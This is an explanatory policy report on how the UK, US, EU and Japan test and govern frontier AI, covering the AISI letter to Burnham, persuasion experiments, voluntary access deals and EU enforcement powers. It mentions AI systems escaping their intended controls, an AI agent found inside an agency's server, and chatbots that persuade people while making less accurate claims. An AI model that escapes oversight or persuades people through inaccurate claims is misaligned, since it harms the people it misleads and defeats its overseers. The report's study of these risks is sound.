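In late November 2026, several of these channels were used within three days. On Saturday the 28th, Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis and pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, dated their letter to him the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). On Monday, Burnham had the letter published and took its message to the Liaison Committee, the panel of senior MPs that questions prime ministers.

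The subject was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human involvement. The AI Security Institute published an explanation the same day. According to its *Technical primer*, AI agents at the leading companies already write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, and in some projects they propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge the results. The worry is a feedback loop in which better AI can do more research, which produces better AI. Dangerous skills such as hacking could then emerge before anyone had measured them or built safeguards.

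De Zoete and Burnikell made three main claims, in passages that Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes:

- AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this speeds up development.
- AI's abilities could come to advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors believed this but remained "highly uncertain".
- "There is no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

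They added that clear proof of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way.

The figures behind the letter concern hacking. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the length of the tasks AI could complete alone was doubling in under five months, down from eight. This is good evidence that models are getting better at hacking at an increasing rate, but only indirect evidence about self-improvement, because bigger computers and more human researchers could produce the same trend. To separate these causes, AISI would need to know how much of the AI companies' work is now done by AI, and the companies hold most of that information.

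The claim about late evidence is a sound reason to prepare early, as people do for earthquakes. It also makes the warning hard to disprove, since a quiet year would be consistent with it. An official can reasonably act on such a warning if the burden of preparing is small compared with the possible harm, but should not treat it as a measurement of the risk.

Burnham kept the caveat "highly uncertain" when he quoted the central sentence to the committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He used stronger language himself, telling MPs that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" and that nations had to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) repeated the warning about a tipping point but left out the caveat.

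Burnham also connected this fairly abstract danger to a cyberattack that had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He told the committee that the attackers had used AI tools, while his office wrote more cautiously that the attack's speed and nature suggested they had. He added that November had brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. Part of that increase may be because victims and investigators have become better at recognising AI's involvement. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to make AI the centre of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies.

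According to the government's website, the AI Security Institute (2026) letter went online at 15:24 London time. About three hours later, The Straits Times in Singapore published a report by the news agency Reuters that included the key sentence in full. ABC News in the United States published most of the same sentence in a report by another agency, the Associated Press. Both agencies sell their reports to outlets around the world, many of which translate them. Newspapers with very different readers can therefore print the same paragraph about AI on the same day.

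### What each of the four has on its list

The official documents overlap a good deal, though they differ in purpose. The table compares AISI's work, the task list Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the American centre in 2025, the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and Japan AISI's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024). The EU code helps developers comply with the AI Act.

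| Threat | UK | USA | EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly as attacks on the AI system itself |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, with radiological and nuclear | Under harmful output, such as help with terrorism |
| Loss of control | Yes | Not named | Yes | No separate entry |
| Manipulation of opinion | Yes, through research on persuasion | Only as foreign influence through adversaries' AI | Yes | Yes, with misinformation |
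| Notable additions | Criminal misuse | Hidden backdoors in foreign models; foreign regulation | Fundamental rights | Fairness, privacy, explainability |

Cyberattacks and weapons appear in some form in all four columns. Security ministries had staff, budgets and allies for dealing with both long before language models existed, so officials can easily list AI as a new tool for a familiar enemy.

The countries differ more on loss of control. The American list gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of "demonstrable risks" and omits loss of control, which was hard to demonstrate in 2025. The incidents of 2026 make that a weaker reason to omit it. Most of the Japanese guide's ten headings, which include fairness, privacy, robustness and data quality, would suit a company that wants to put a reliable chatbot on the market. This could reflect a public that worries less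 about catastrophe, but the guide's business readership would explain it equally well.

The EU adds the most to the shared list of fears, because the AI Act defines systemic risk to include harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A model that discriminates against job applicants could fall under European law even if it doesn't endanger national security. Britain narrowed its institute's focus in February 2025, when the government renamed AISI and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States adds fears about backdoors in Chinese models and about foreign regulation, which in practice includes rules like the EU's.

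The UK, USA, EU and Japan agree most about what criminals and hostile states might do with AI. They agree less about what AI might do by itself, and least about what companies might do to citizens with it.

### AI that changes minds

Manipulation differs from the other threats because it acts on the information ecosystem. A public misled about AI, or anything else, will give its government worse instructions.

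*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), published in Science, reports three experiments by researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities. The experiments tested how well AI can change people's political views, using 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants talked, typically for about nine minutes, with a model instructed to persuade them of a position. They then rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of a control group.

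A chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and over a third of the chat's effect remained a month later. Combining the most effective methods moved people by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start.

Tailoring AI's message to each person's profile, which many people had feared, added less than a point to its persuasive effect. Extra training for persuasion mattered far more, raising the effect by up to 51%, while better instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most effective simple instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. A small group with a modest model and the right training could therefore persuade people nearly as well as a leading company's model, which makes the threat harder to contain by focusing on the most advanced models.

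The team checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When GPT-4o was instructed to supply information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims may not be what persuaded people, since a model that produces claims faster may simply make more mistakes, but they still leave listeners misinformed.

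It is unclear how far these results carry over to Japan. The participants were British, discussed British politics in English, and were paid to stay for the whole conversation, whereas people outside an experiment can leave at any time. Japanese respondents also tend to choose the middle of survey scales more often than British or American ones do, so the same change of mind could produce a smaller change in their scores. A model may also argue less persuasively in Japanese than in English.

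The closest test comes from elections in other countries. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had models argue for candidates in the USA, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. Chatbots can therefore persuade people outside Britain too, but the effect varied more than twofold between countries, and the two largest effects came from countries with different languages. The effect may have been smaller in the USA because voters there already knew so much about Trump.

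The mechanism is more likely to carry over to Japan than the numbers, because supplying many relevant claims quickly should work on anyone who takes factual arguments seriously. The Reuters Institute found that Japanese use of most news sources has hardly changed, except that AI chatbots have gained users among the middle-aged as well as the young. But the 16-point figure is British, and officials in Tokyo would need an experiment in Japanese to know whether it applies there.

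### How much the agreement proves

When four governments name the same danger, their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it independently than if they all relied on one source. Suppose an official thinks a danger is as likely to be real as not, and that a warning is three times as likely if the danger is real than if it is not. One warning raises the probability to 75%. Four independent warnings each triple the odds, bringing them to 81 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. But if all four governments are repeating one source, the three extra warnings add no evidence, and the official should stay at 75%.

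Countries came to share these fears partly independently, but there are signs of heavy borrowing. In 2026 Burnham consulted or planned to call the same three company heads who had met Sunak in 2023. The two persuasion studies also have authors in common.

Dependence on developers matters more because they have several stakes in the answer. A company may exaggerate its models' power to impress investors, or play down the danger to avoid regulation. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic caution the public about self-improving AI while they work towards it. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of failing to act responsibly. He insisted that their staff's fear of catastrophe was "not a marketing stunt", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns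 of catastrophe*. He is hard to accuse of salesmanship because he gave up his job to issue the warning. But he formed his views while working alongside people he criticised, so his account is better evidence of their sincerity than of the danger.

The case for fearing AI cyberattacks meets this test best. Institutes have themselves measured AI's ability to carry out attacks, and victims have their own records. An Australian agency, for example, found that an AI agent had been inside its server without relying on any theory of AI. Some of the decisive evidence on biological weapons is secret, so governments can compare it with each other, but outsiders have to take their agreement largely on trust.

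Recursive self-improvement has the least independent support. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, brought experts together to discuss how far AI could automate AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* records both consensus and disagreement, and attributes much of the disagreement to different assumptions. According to AISI's own primer, progress could slow down as well as speed up. The letter to Burnham reflects the many developments since the workshop, but the newest evidence is held by a few companies.

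Beliefs taken from others can still be correct. Most people are right to accept that smoking causes cancer without having studied it themselves, because many separate teams have. A government that wants independent evidence about AI has to send its own testers to examine the models, and in Britain and the USA they can do so only with the developers' permission.

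## How the UK and the USA built institutes on voluntary agreements

In 2023 the British and American governments both wanted to start testing frontier models within months, and a law would have taken years. They used their existing budgets and powers and asked the companies for access, so the two institutes started with nearly the same design. Britain has since kept adding money and staff to its institute, while the American one has gone through a change of US president, a new mandate and several directors.

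### A start-up inside the British government

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, the small unit that later became AISI. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just published an essay in the Financial Times urging companies to slow their race towards "God-like AI". In June, about seven weeks after the funding announcement, Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. The taskforce did not yet have a team that could make much use of this access.

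No Act of Parliament created the taskforce or the institute. AISI is a directorate (a division of a government department), as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it in 2025. Ministers can set up a directorate without a vote in Parliament, which explains how quickly they created the institute. They can also move, shrink or close a directorate without a vote. It has no legal powers over companies unless Parliament grants them.

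The institute found it harder to recruit staff than to secure funding. People who can test frontier models can usually earn far more at the companies that build them than on ordinary civil service pay. The institute added a technical allowance to its researchers' basic salaries, and by 2024 it was advertising posts at up to £145,000. It hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI. It also opened an office in San Francisco, close to the companies. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff.

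Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this recruitment among AISI's main successes, since it drew top technical people into government for less than the private sector pays. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is more worried about it. In its November 2026 report, the committee attributes AISI's work so far to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and calls on the government to protect both. A company could weaken AISI by hiring the twenty people who know how to run the tests, even if it granted all of AISI's requests.

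Recruiting from the companies also puts AISI's independence at risk. Former employees know how developers build and check their models, and the companies' engineers trust them, but some may hope to go back. There is no sign that this has softened AISI's findings, but a public body that relies on the companies for both the models it tests and many of its recruits needs clear rules about conflicts of interest.

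### From safety to security

When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025 to stress crime and national security, he said its work would not change. AISI set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study how criminals might use AI for fraud, child sexual abuse and cyberattacks. The institute was also to work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

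The timing suggests that the government also had a diplomatic reason. A few days earlier, at the AI summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Having "Safety" in the British institute's name had probably become awkward in Washington, where the institute needed support. This is an inference, because the government did not give it as a reason.

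Kyle's assurance has held up fairly well for the most speculative dangers. AISI still works on loss of control. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. The real loss was on bias, which AISI no longer covers. Someone whom an algorithm wrongly refuses a loan or a benefit has to turn to British regulators instead.

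### What Britain pays for

By 2025 AISI had about £66 million a year. The government's Spending Review that June gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World. The review set departments' running budgets for three years and their investment budgets for four, so the £240 million comes to between £60 million and £80 million a year.

The Budget of 28 October 2026 added just under £500 million in security measures. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced most of them four days earlier, and Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported the others on the day.

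| Measure | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | A £100m laboratory to detect biological threats; surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI agents for cyber defence |
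| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Detecting and responding to AI systems that escape their intended controls |
| Cybersecurity of public services | £24m | Hospitals, schools and local authorities |
| **Total** | **£479m** | |

AISI's share is therefore about a quarter, and only part of that goes to testing. HM Treasury gave no separate figure for testing. The announcement also didn't specify how many years the £120 million covers. If it covers the same period as the £240 million, AISI's budget has risen by half.

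Most of the remaining money pays for defence. This makes sense if the government expects dangerous abilities to spread whatever the testers find. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind the leading closed models, which suggests that these abilities will spread. AISI can warn that a model is good at breaking into hospital networks, but somebody else has to repair the networks. The new agentic unit also responds to AI systems that have already escaped control, which AISI was never equipped to do.

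OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is spending on it. The credits don't go to AISI, but the government is accepting a large gift from two companies whose models it tests and whose goodwill it needs to test them. A minister deciding whether to publish an embarrassing result about either company would be aware of the gift.

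Parliament's scrutiny has also become more complicated, because the committee that wrote the most thorough recent report on AISI examines the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while the government has assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office.

### What the developers promised Britain

The access that Sunak announced in 2023 was slow to arrive. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let the institute test their models before release. Companies had agreed to the principle at Bletchley, but nobody had decided how early a test should start, how much of a model the testers should see, or whether a release should wait for them.

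The arrangements became firmer once the institute had a team that companies found useful. The institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. The British government then signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. Such memoranda set out what each side intends to do and are not normally legally enforceable. These ones combine security research with plans to use the companies' products in public services and to attract investment, so the government deals with the companies as a tester, a customer and a host for their investment.

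Wide cooperation of this kind gives a company more reasons to stay on good terms with AISI, and gives the UK government more to lose from a quarrel. However, a memorandum with a Californian company offers little protection against the US government. In September 2026 the companies were willing to cooperate, but the White House asked them to withhold new models from AISI, which lost access for 17 days.

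### An American institute inside a standards agency

The American institute grew out of Executive Order 14110, an instruction to the federal government that President Joe Biden issued on 30 October 2023. The order required NIST to write guidelines for testing AI. It did not mention an institute, but Biden's administration announced one two days later.

NIST was a sensible home for the American institute. It has set measurement standards for American industry for more than a century and has no power to punish anyone, so companies are used to talking to it. But its culture suits slow, public work that many parties can agree on, such as an encryption standard, which is quite different from testing an unreleased model in secret within a few weeks.

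Biden's order did contain one compulsory element. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require companies to tell the Department of Commerce when they trained a model above a certain size and to share the results of their safety tests. The institute still had no right to test the model itself.

The US AI Safety Institute needed agreements with AI companies to get access to their models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed one that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on their safeguards.

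On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump repealed Biden's order, which ended the reporting duty. The voluntary agreements survived, and that September both companies described flaws in their products that British and American government testers had helped them find. This case shows that compulsory rules don't always last longer than voluntary agreements. The president could revoke the American rule on his own, while the companies had their own reasons for continuing with the tests. A duty in a statute would have been much harder to remove.

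Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in the 2024 budget, and a similar amount for its successor in 2026. Britain's AISI has had roughly eight times as much. These figures slightly overstate the difference, because the American body can call on experts and laboratories elsewhere in a very large federal government. Even so, the USA has spent far less on its civilian testers than the UK, although nearly all the leading closed models are American and the UK has to ask for access to them.

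### A new mandate and a run of directors

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 2025 statement turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, but kept more of the old institute's work than its tone suggested. CAISI was to be industry's main government contact for testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, help them improve security and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security. Its new tasks were to assess foreign AI systems and defend American companies against foreign rules. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, published a month later, CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, which is close to what Biden's institute had been doing.

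Leadership has changed more than the mandate. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. In 2026 Collin Burns was removed after less than a week, according to the French news report *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (24matins, 2026). Chris Fall, a former head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, took over in April and resigned in July.

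The department gave no reason for Fall's resignation. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports an official's claim that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. If so, the turnover would look less alarming, but it would also mean that the government had chosen a temporary director while it was writing its rules for frontier models. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became acting director while also serving as director of NIST. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its director on 6 July, only two weeks before Fall left.

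Turnover does more damage to a body that relies on voluntary agreements than to a regulator, whose powers pass intact to the next director. CAISI depends on companies trusting that the people who receive an unreleased model will protect it, use it well and still be in their jobs when the results come in, and a new director has to earn that trust again.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The most important American measure of 2026 gave the leading part to a different agency. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dates from June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy paper from a think tank in Washington, sets out how it works:

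1. A small group of national security agencies builds a set of benchmarks, or standard tests, for advanced hacking ability. The benchmarks are classified.
2. The group also sets a threshold on those tests, and this is classified too.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, makes the final decision on whether a model meets the threshold. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
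4. The government asks developers who take part in the scheme to make a covered model available to it for up to 30 days before anyone outside receives it.
5. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they can prepare before everyone else has it.

The scheme is voluntary and concerns hacking. It would presumably not cover a model that gave excellent advice on making a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking.

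The order of release is the cleverest part of the scheme. If a model can find security holes faster than people can, an electricity company benefits greatly from running it on its own systems a few weeks before criminals can get it. The scheme can give defenders this head start because the developer controls access to a closed model, so it can't do the same with an open-weight model built abroad.

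A government review that delayed a release by the full 30 days would also shorten the developer's four-to-seven-month lead over open-weight models in hacking by between a seventh and a quarter. A company can reduce this loss by running its own final tests during the review. It can also decline to take part, but few American developers would want to explain that decision to the White House.

The government requests access to an unreleased model once it decides the model is covered, but it needs to know a good deal about the model to decide that. The developer therefore probably has to share results or an early version first. If companies don't do so in time, the threshold matters less than it seems.

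The Federation of American Scientists has two main criticisms of the order. First, the NSA's director both helps set the standard and judges which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Second, the order gives no public criteria for trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model is worth a lot of money. A power company with early access can repair its systems before its competitors can, and the competitors can't find out why they didn't qualify.

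There is good reason for secrecy in the first case. If developers knew the exact tests, they could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government could learn which abilities the NSA fears most. But the test questions can stay secret without the same agency setting the pass mark and doing the marking. The Federation suggests that the Department of Defense bring in outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have security clearance and secure buildings and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Outside assessment would add time, which matters when the whole window is 30 days, but a second opinion seems worth the delay.

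The second criticism is harder to answer, because there is no obvious security reason to hide what a hospital or a bank must do to qualify as a trusted partner. The Federation proposes that NIST publish criteria for this status.

The unpublished August framework puts the order into practice. The White House arranged to discuss it with the industry on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The companies that have to follow the framework may therefore understand it quite well, while Congress, allied governments and the public have to guess what it contains.

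### What is left for CAISI

The order leaves CAISI with an awkward share of the work, because Lutnick had assigned it unclassified evaluations and the government has now decided to classify the decisive tests of hacking ability and let the NSA make the final judgment. CAISI keeps its agreements with developers, its assessments of Chinese models, its work on voluntary standards, and tests in areas such as biology that the new benchmarks don't cover. Its staff can also work in classified settings, so they may well help with the NSA's tests. But developers who want to know whether they can release a model next month have to care more about the NSA's opinion.

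This division makes some sense, because the NSA employs many of the best hackers in the American government and knows which foreign networks and weapons the country most needs to protect. CAISI would have needed years and a much larger budget to match it. But the division also makes testing less open. NIST publishes its methods, so companies and foreign institutes can criticise them. An intelligence agency publishes very little, so the rest of the world learns less from each American test than it would have under the 2024 arrangement.

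### The argument over voluntary access

Neither AISI nor CAISI can make a developer hand over a model. Developers who expect a good result have good reason to agree to testing, but those whose models have behaved strangely in training, or who are rushing to release before a rival, have the most to lose from it. Voluntary access is therefore likely to fail for the models that most need testing. A long record of successful tests can't rule this out, because it includes only the models that companies chose to share.

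The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. For example, OpenAI was late to warn Australia about the Medicare break-in.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can point to its speed. Britain had promises of access within weeks and was testing unreleased models within about a year and a half. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. By then AISI had tested several generations of models, and developers could fix the flaws it found before release. A British law passed in 2023 might also be outdated by now, since it would have predated most of today's AI agents.

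The other argument for voluntary agreements is that they encourage candour. An engineer can tell a helpful outside tester that a safeguard is weak and ask for advice. If the tester could fine the company, the company's lawyers would want to read every message first. American aviation offers some support for this argument. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system in which pilots report their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. Pilots have sent in a very large number of reports that they might otherwise have kept to themselves.

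But aviation also shows that a safety system can combine candid reporting with legal compulsion. Airlines must report accidents by law, and the regulator can ground an aircraft. People can be candid with NASA because it is a separate body with no power to punish them. A country could copy this for AI by keeping AISI or CAISI as the trusted tester and giving the legal powers to another body.

The evidence for candour in AI is also mixed. Companies give government testers versions of their models with the safeguards removed, which takes considerable trust. They are more guarded with the public, and because disclosure depends on their consent, they can withhold uncomfortable findings. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026), a British MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, complains that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside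 evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The redactions may have had good security reasons, but only Anthropic and the evaluator can judge them.

The voluntary approach has been a good way to start, but it looks inadequate as a permanent arrangement. It let capable people test real models years before a law could have, and they found many flaws that the companies wanted to know about. But there is little evidence so far of what would happen if a test threatened a release worth billions of dollars.

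### Proposals for legal powers

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for legislation, repeated the idea in vaguer terms. More than two years later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

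The committee lists ten gaps. Several concern powers that a regulator would normally have: access to models, independent checks on developers' safety claims, compulsory incident reporting, and the ability to restrict or stop a release. Others concern controls on how companies train models and use them internally before release, and protection for whistleblowers. The committee also suggests a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm. With a broad duty, Parliament wouldn't have to predict each new danger, but companies would complain, with some reason, that they couldn't know in advance what it required.

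All of this is harder for Britain because most of the developers are, as the committee acknowledges, in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could do what the EU does and regulate the products companies sell in its market, wherever they are built. But American companies have already delayed some AI products in Europe because of the EU's rules, and they would find it easier to delay them in Britain, which has about 69 million people compared with the EU's roughly 450 million. A British power to demand a model would work best if other countries had the same power, so that a company couldn't avoid it by skipping one country.

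Andy Burnham seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. When he appeared before senior MPs on 30 November 2026, he offered four principles for an international discussion. People must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly. Independent experts should check whether developers are managing the risks, and might work inside the companies. Finally, AI should serve the public good, and he added that the most powerful models should be in the hands of good actors and out of reach of bad ones.

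Placing experts inside the laboratories would go much further than pre-release testing, because they could see how a company uses a model before it tells anyone the model exists. The danger of self-improving AI would first appear during this internal use. But without a law guaranteeing the experts access, a company could ask them to leave.

Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles. Burnham replied that he had developed them partly from conversations with the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there had told him intervention was needed. The Straits Times reports that he wants the G20 to reach an agreement in 2027. Reaching that agreement is the hardest part, and it is a year away and depends on a group that includes China, Russia and the United States. In the meantime, according to Koopman, British ministers plan a narrower consultation on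 who should be liable for cyber breaches and what to do about technology that is insecure from the start.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help British testing companies grow, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and research how to verify what developers and AI agents have done. Other institutes and independent testers already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and AISI could do all of this work without access to unreleased American models. The plan would make AISI more resilient, but it wouldn't replace early tests, because once a developer has published a model's weights, a tester who finds a serious danger can only tell people to prepare for it.

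In the United States, the bill that a House committee advanced in June would establish CAISI in law, which would at least make it harder for an administration to abolish. Some states have gone further than the federal government. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, and fines those that don't. The Federation of American Scientists proposes outside assessors and public criteria for Executive Order 14409. These would make the federal tests more credible, but developers could still refuse the tests.

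## How the EU and Japan built theirs

The EU created its AI Office to enforce the AI Act before the Act had come into force. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the Act in December 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February, more than five months before the Act did. Japan had no AI law when it opened its institute in February 2024, and the law it passed in 2025 imposes no fines.

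### An office inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy. A separate EU agency would normally have needed its own legislation, but the Commission could set up an office by itself. Under the founding decision, the Commission staffed the office with officials from within the department and funded its operations from an existing programme.

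The same decision made the Office responsible for both the international work of a safety institute and investigating breaches of the Act. If a British tester warns the Office about a flaw, the warning goes directly to the body that can act against the developer, whereas a separate European institute would have had to pass it on.

Member states can still have their own institutes. France joined the Network as a founding member alongside the EU, and Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to establish an institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, 2026). They have good reason to do so, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The Office has no intelligence service behind it, so a classified test for biological weapons is better suited to a French or German institute.

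### Which models pose a systemic risk

The Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model as one that can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

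A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, it would need 1.8 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold.

The threshold is easy to check, but it measures the size of a training run, not the danger of the resulting model. DeepSeek-V3 was the Chinese model behind R1, which sent American technology shares down in January 2025. It used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Act lets the Commission designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, and lets a developer above the threshold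 argue that its model doesn't pose one.

### What developers must do

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. It exempts open-weight developers from much of the documentation unless their model poses a systemic risk.

Developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must assess and reduce the models' systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends.

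Under the Act, a developer can release a model without a licence or the Office's approval, and is the first to judge whether the model is safe enough.

The Act states these duties in only a few sentences, so independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to fill in the details. The Commission published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. According to Euronews (2025), the Commission indicated that companies that didn't sign could expect more scrutiny.

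OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral all signed that summer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, complaining that the code went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The code therefore covers most of the best closed models but not the Chinese open-weight models that trail them by a few months.

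Under two of the code's commitments, signatories must give the Office information that AISI and CAISI have to ask for. They must report on a systemic-risk model's dangers and safeguards, normally by the day of release, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days of learning about it. OpenAI took much longer than five days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in.

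### The powers that began in August 2026

Developers' duties started on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers, which the European Commission lists on its help page for the Act:

1. It can request documents and information.
2. It can request access to a model and evaluate it, and the Act lets it appoint outside experts to do this.
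3. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can impose fines. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

A company that refuses an information request can be fined for the refusal itself, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

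The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to a European Commission press release. The powers over general-purpose models began on time. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had noted during the negotiations that the proposed delay did not directly affect these powers.

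### What the Office has done with them

The Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a developer's risk assessments with the developer. It held these throughout the first year and planned to continue them, using its formal powers only when talking was not enough.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and thinks the requests show that the Office now expects companies to have their paperwork ready. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs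 pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

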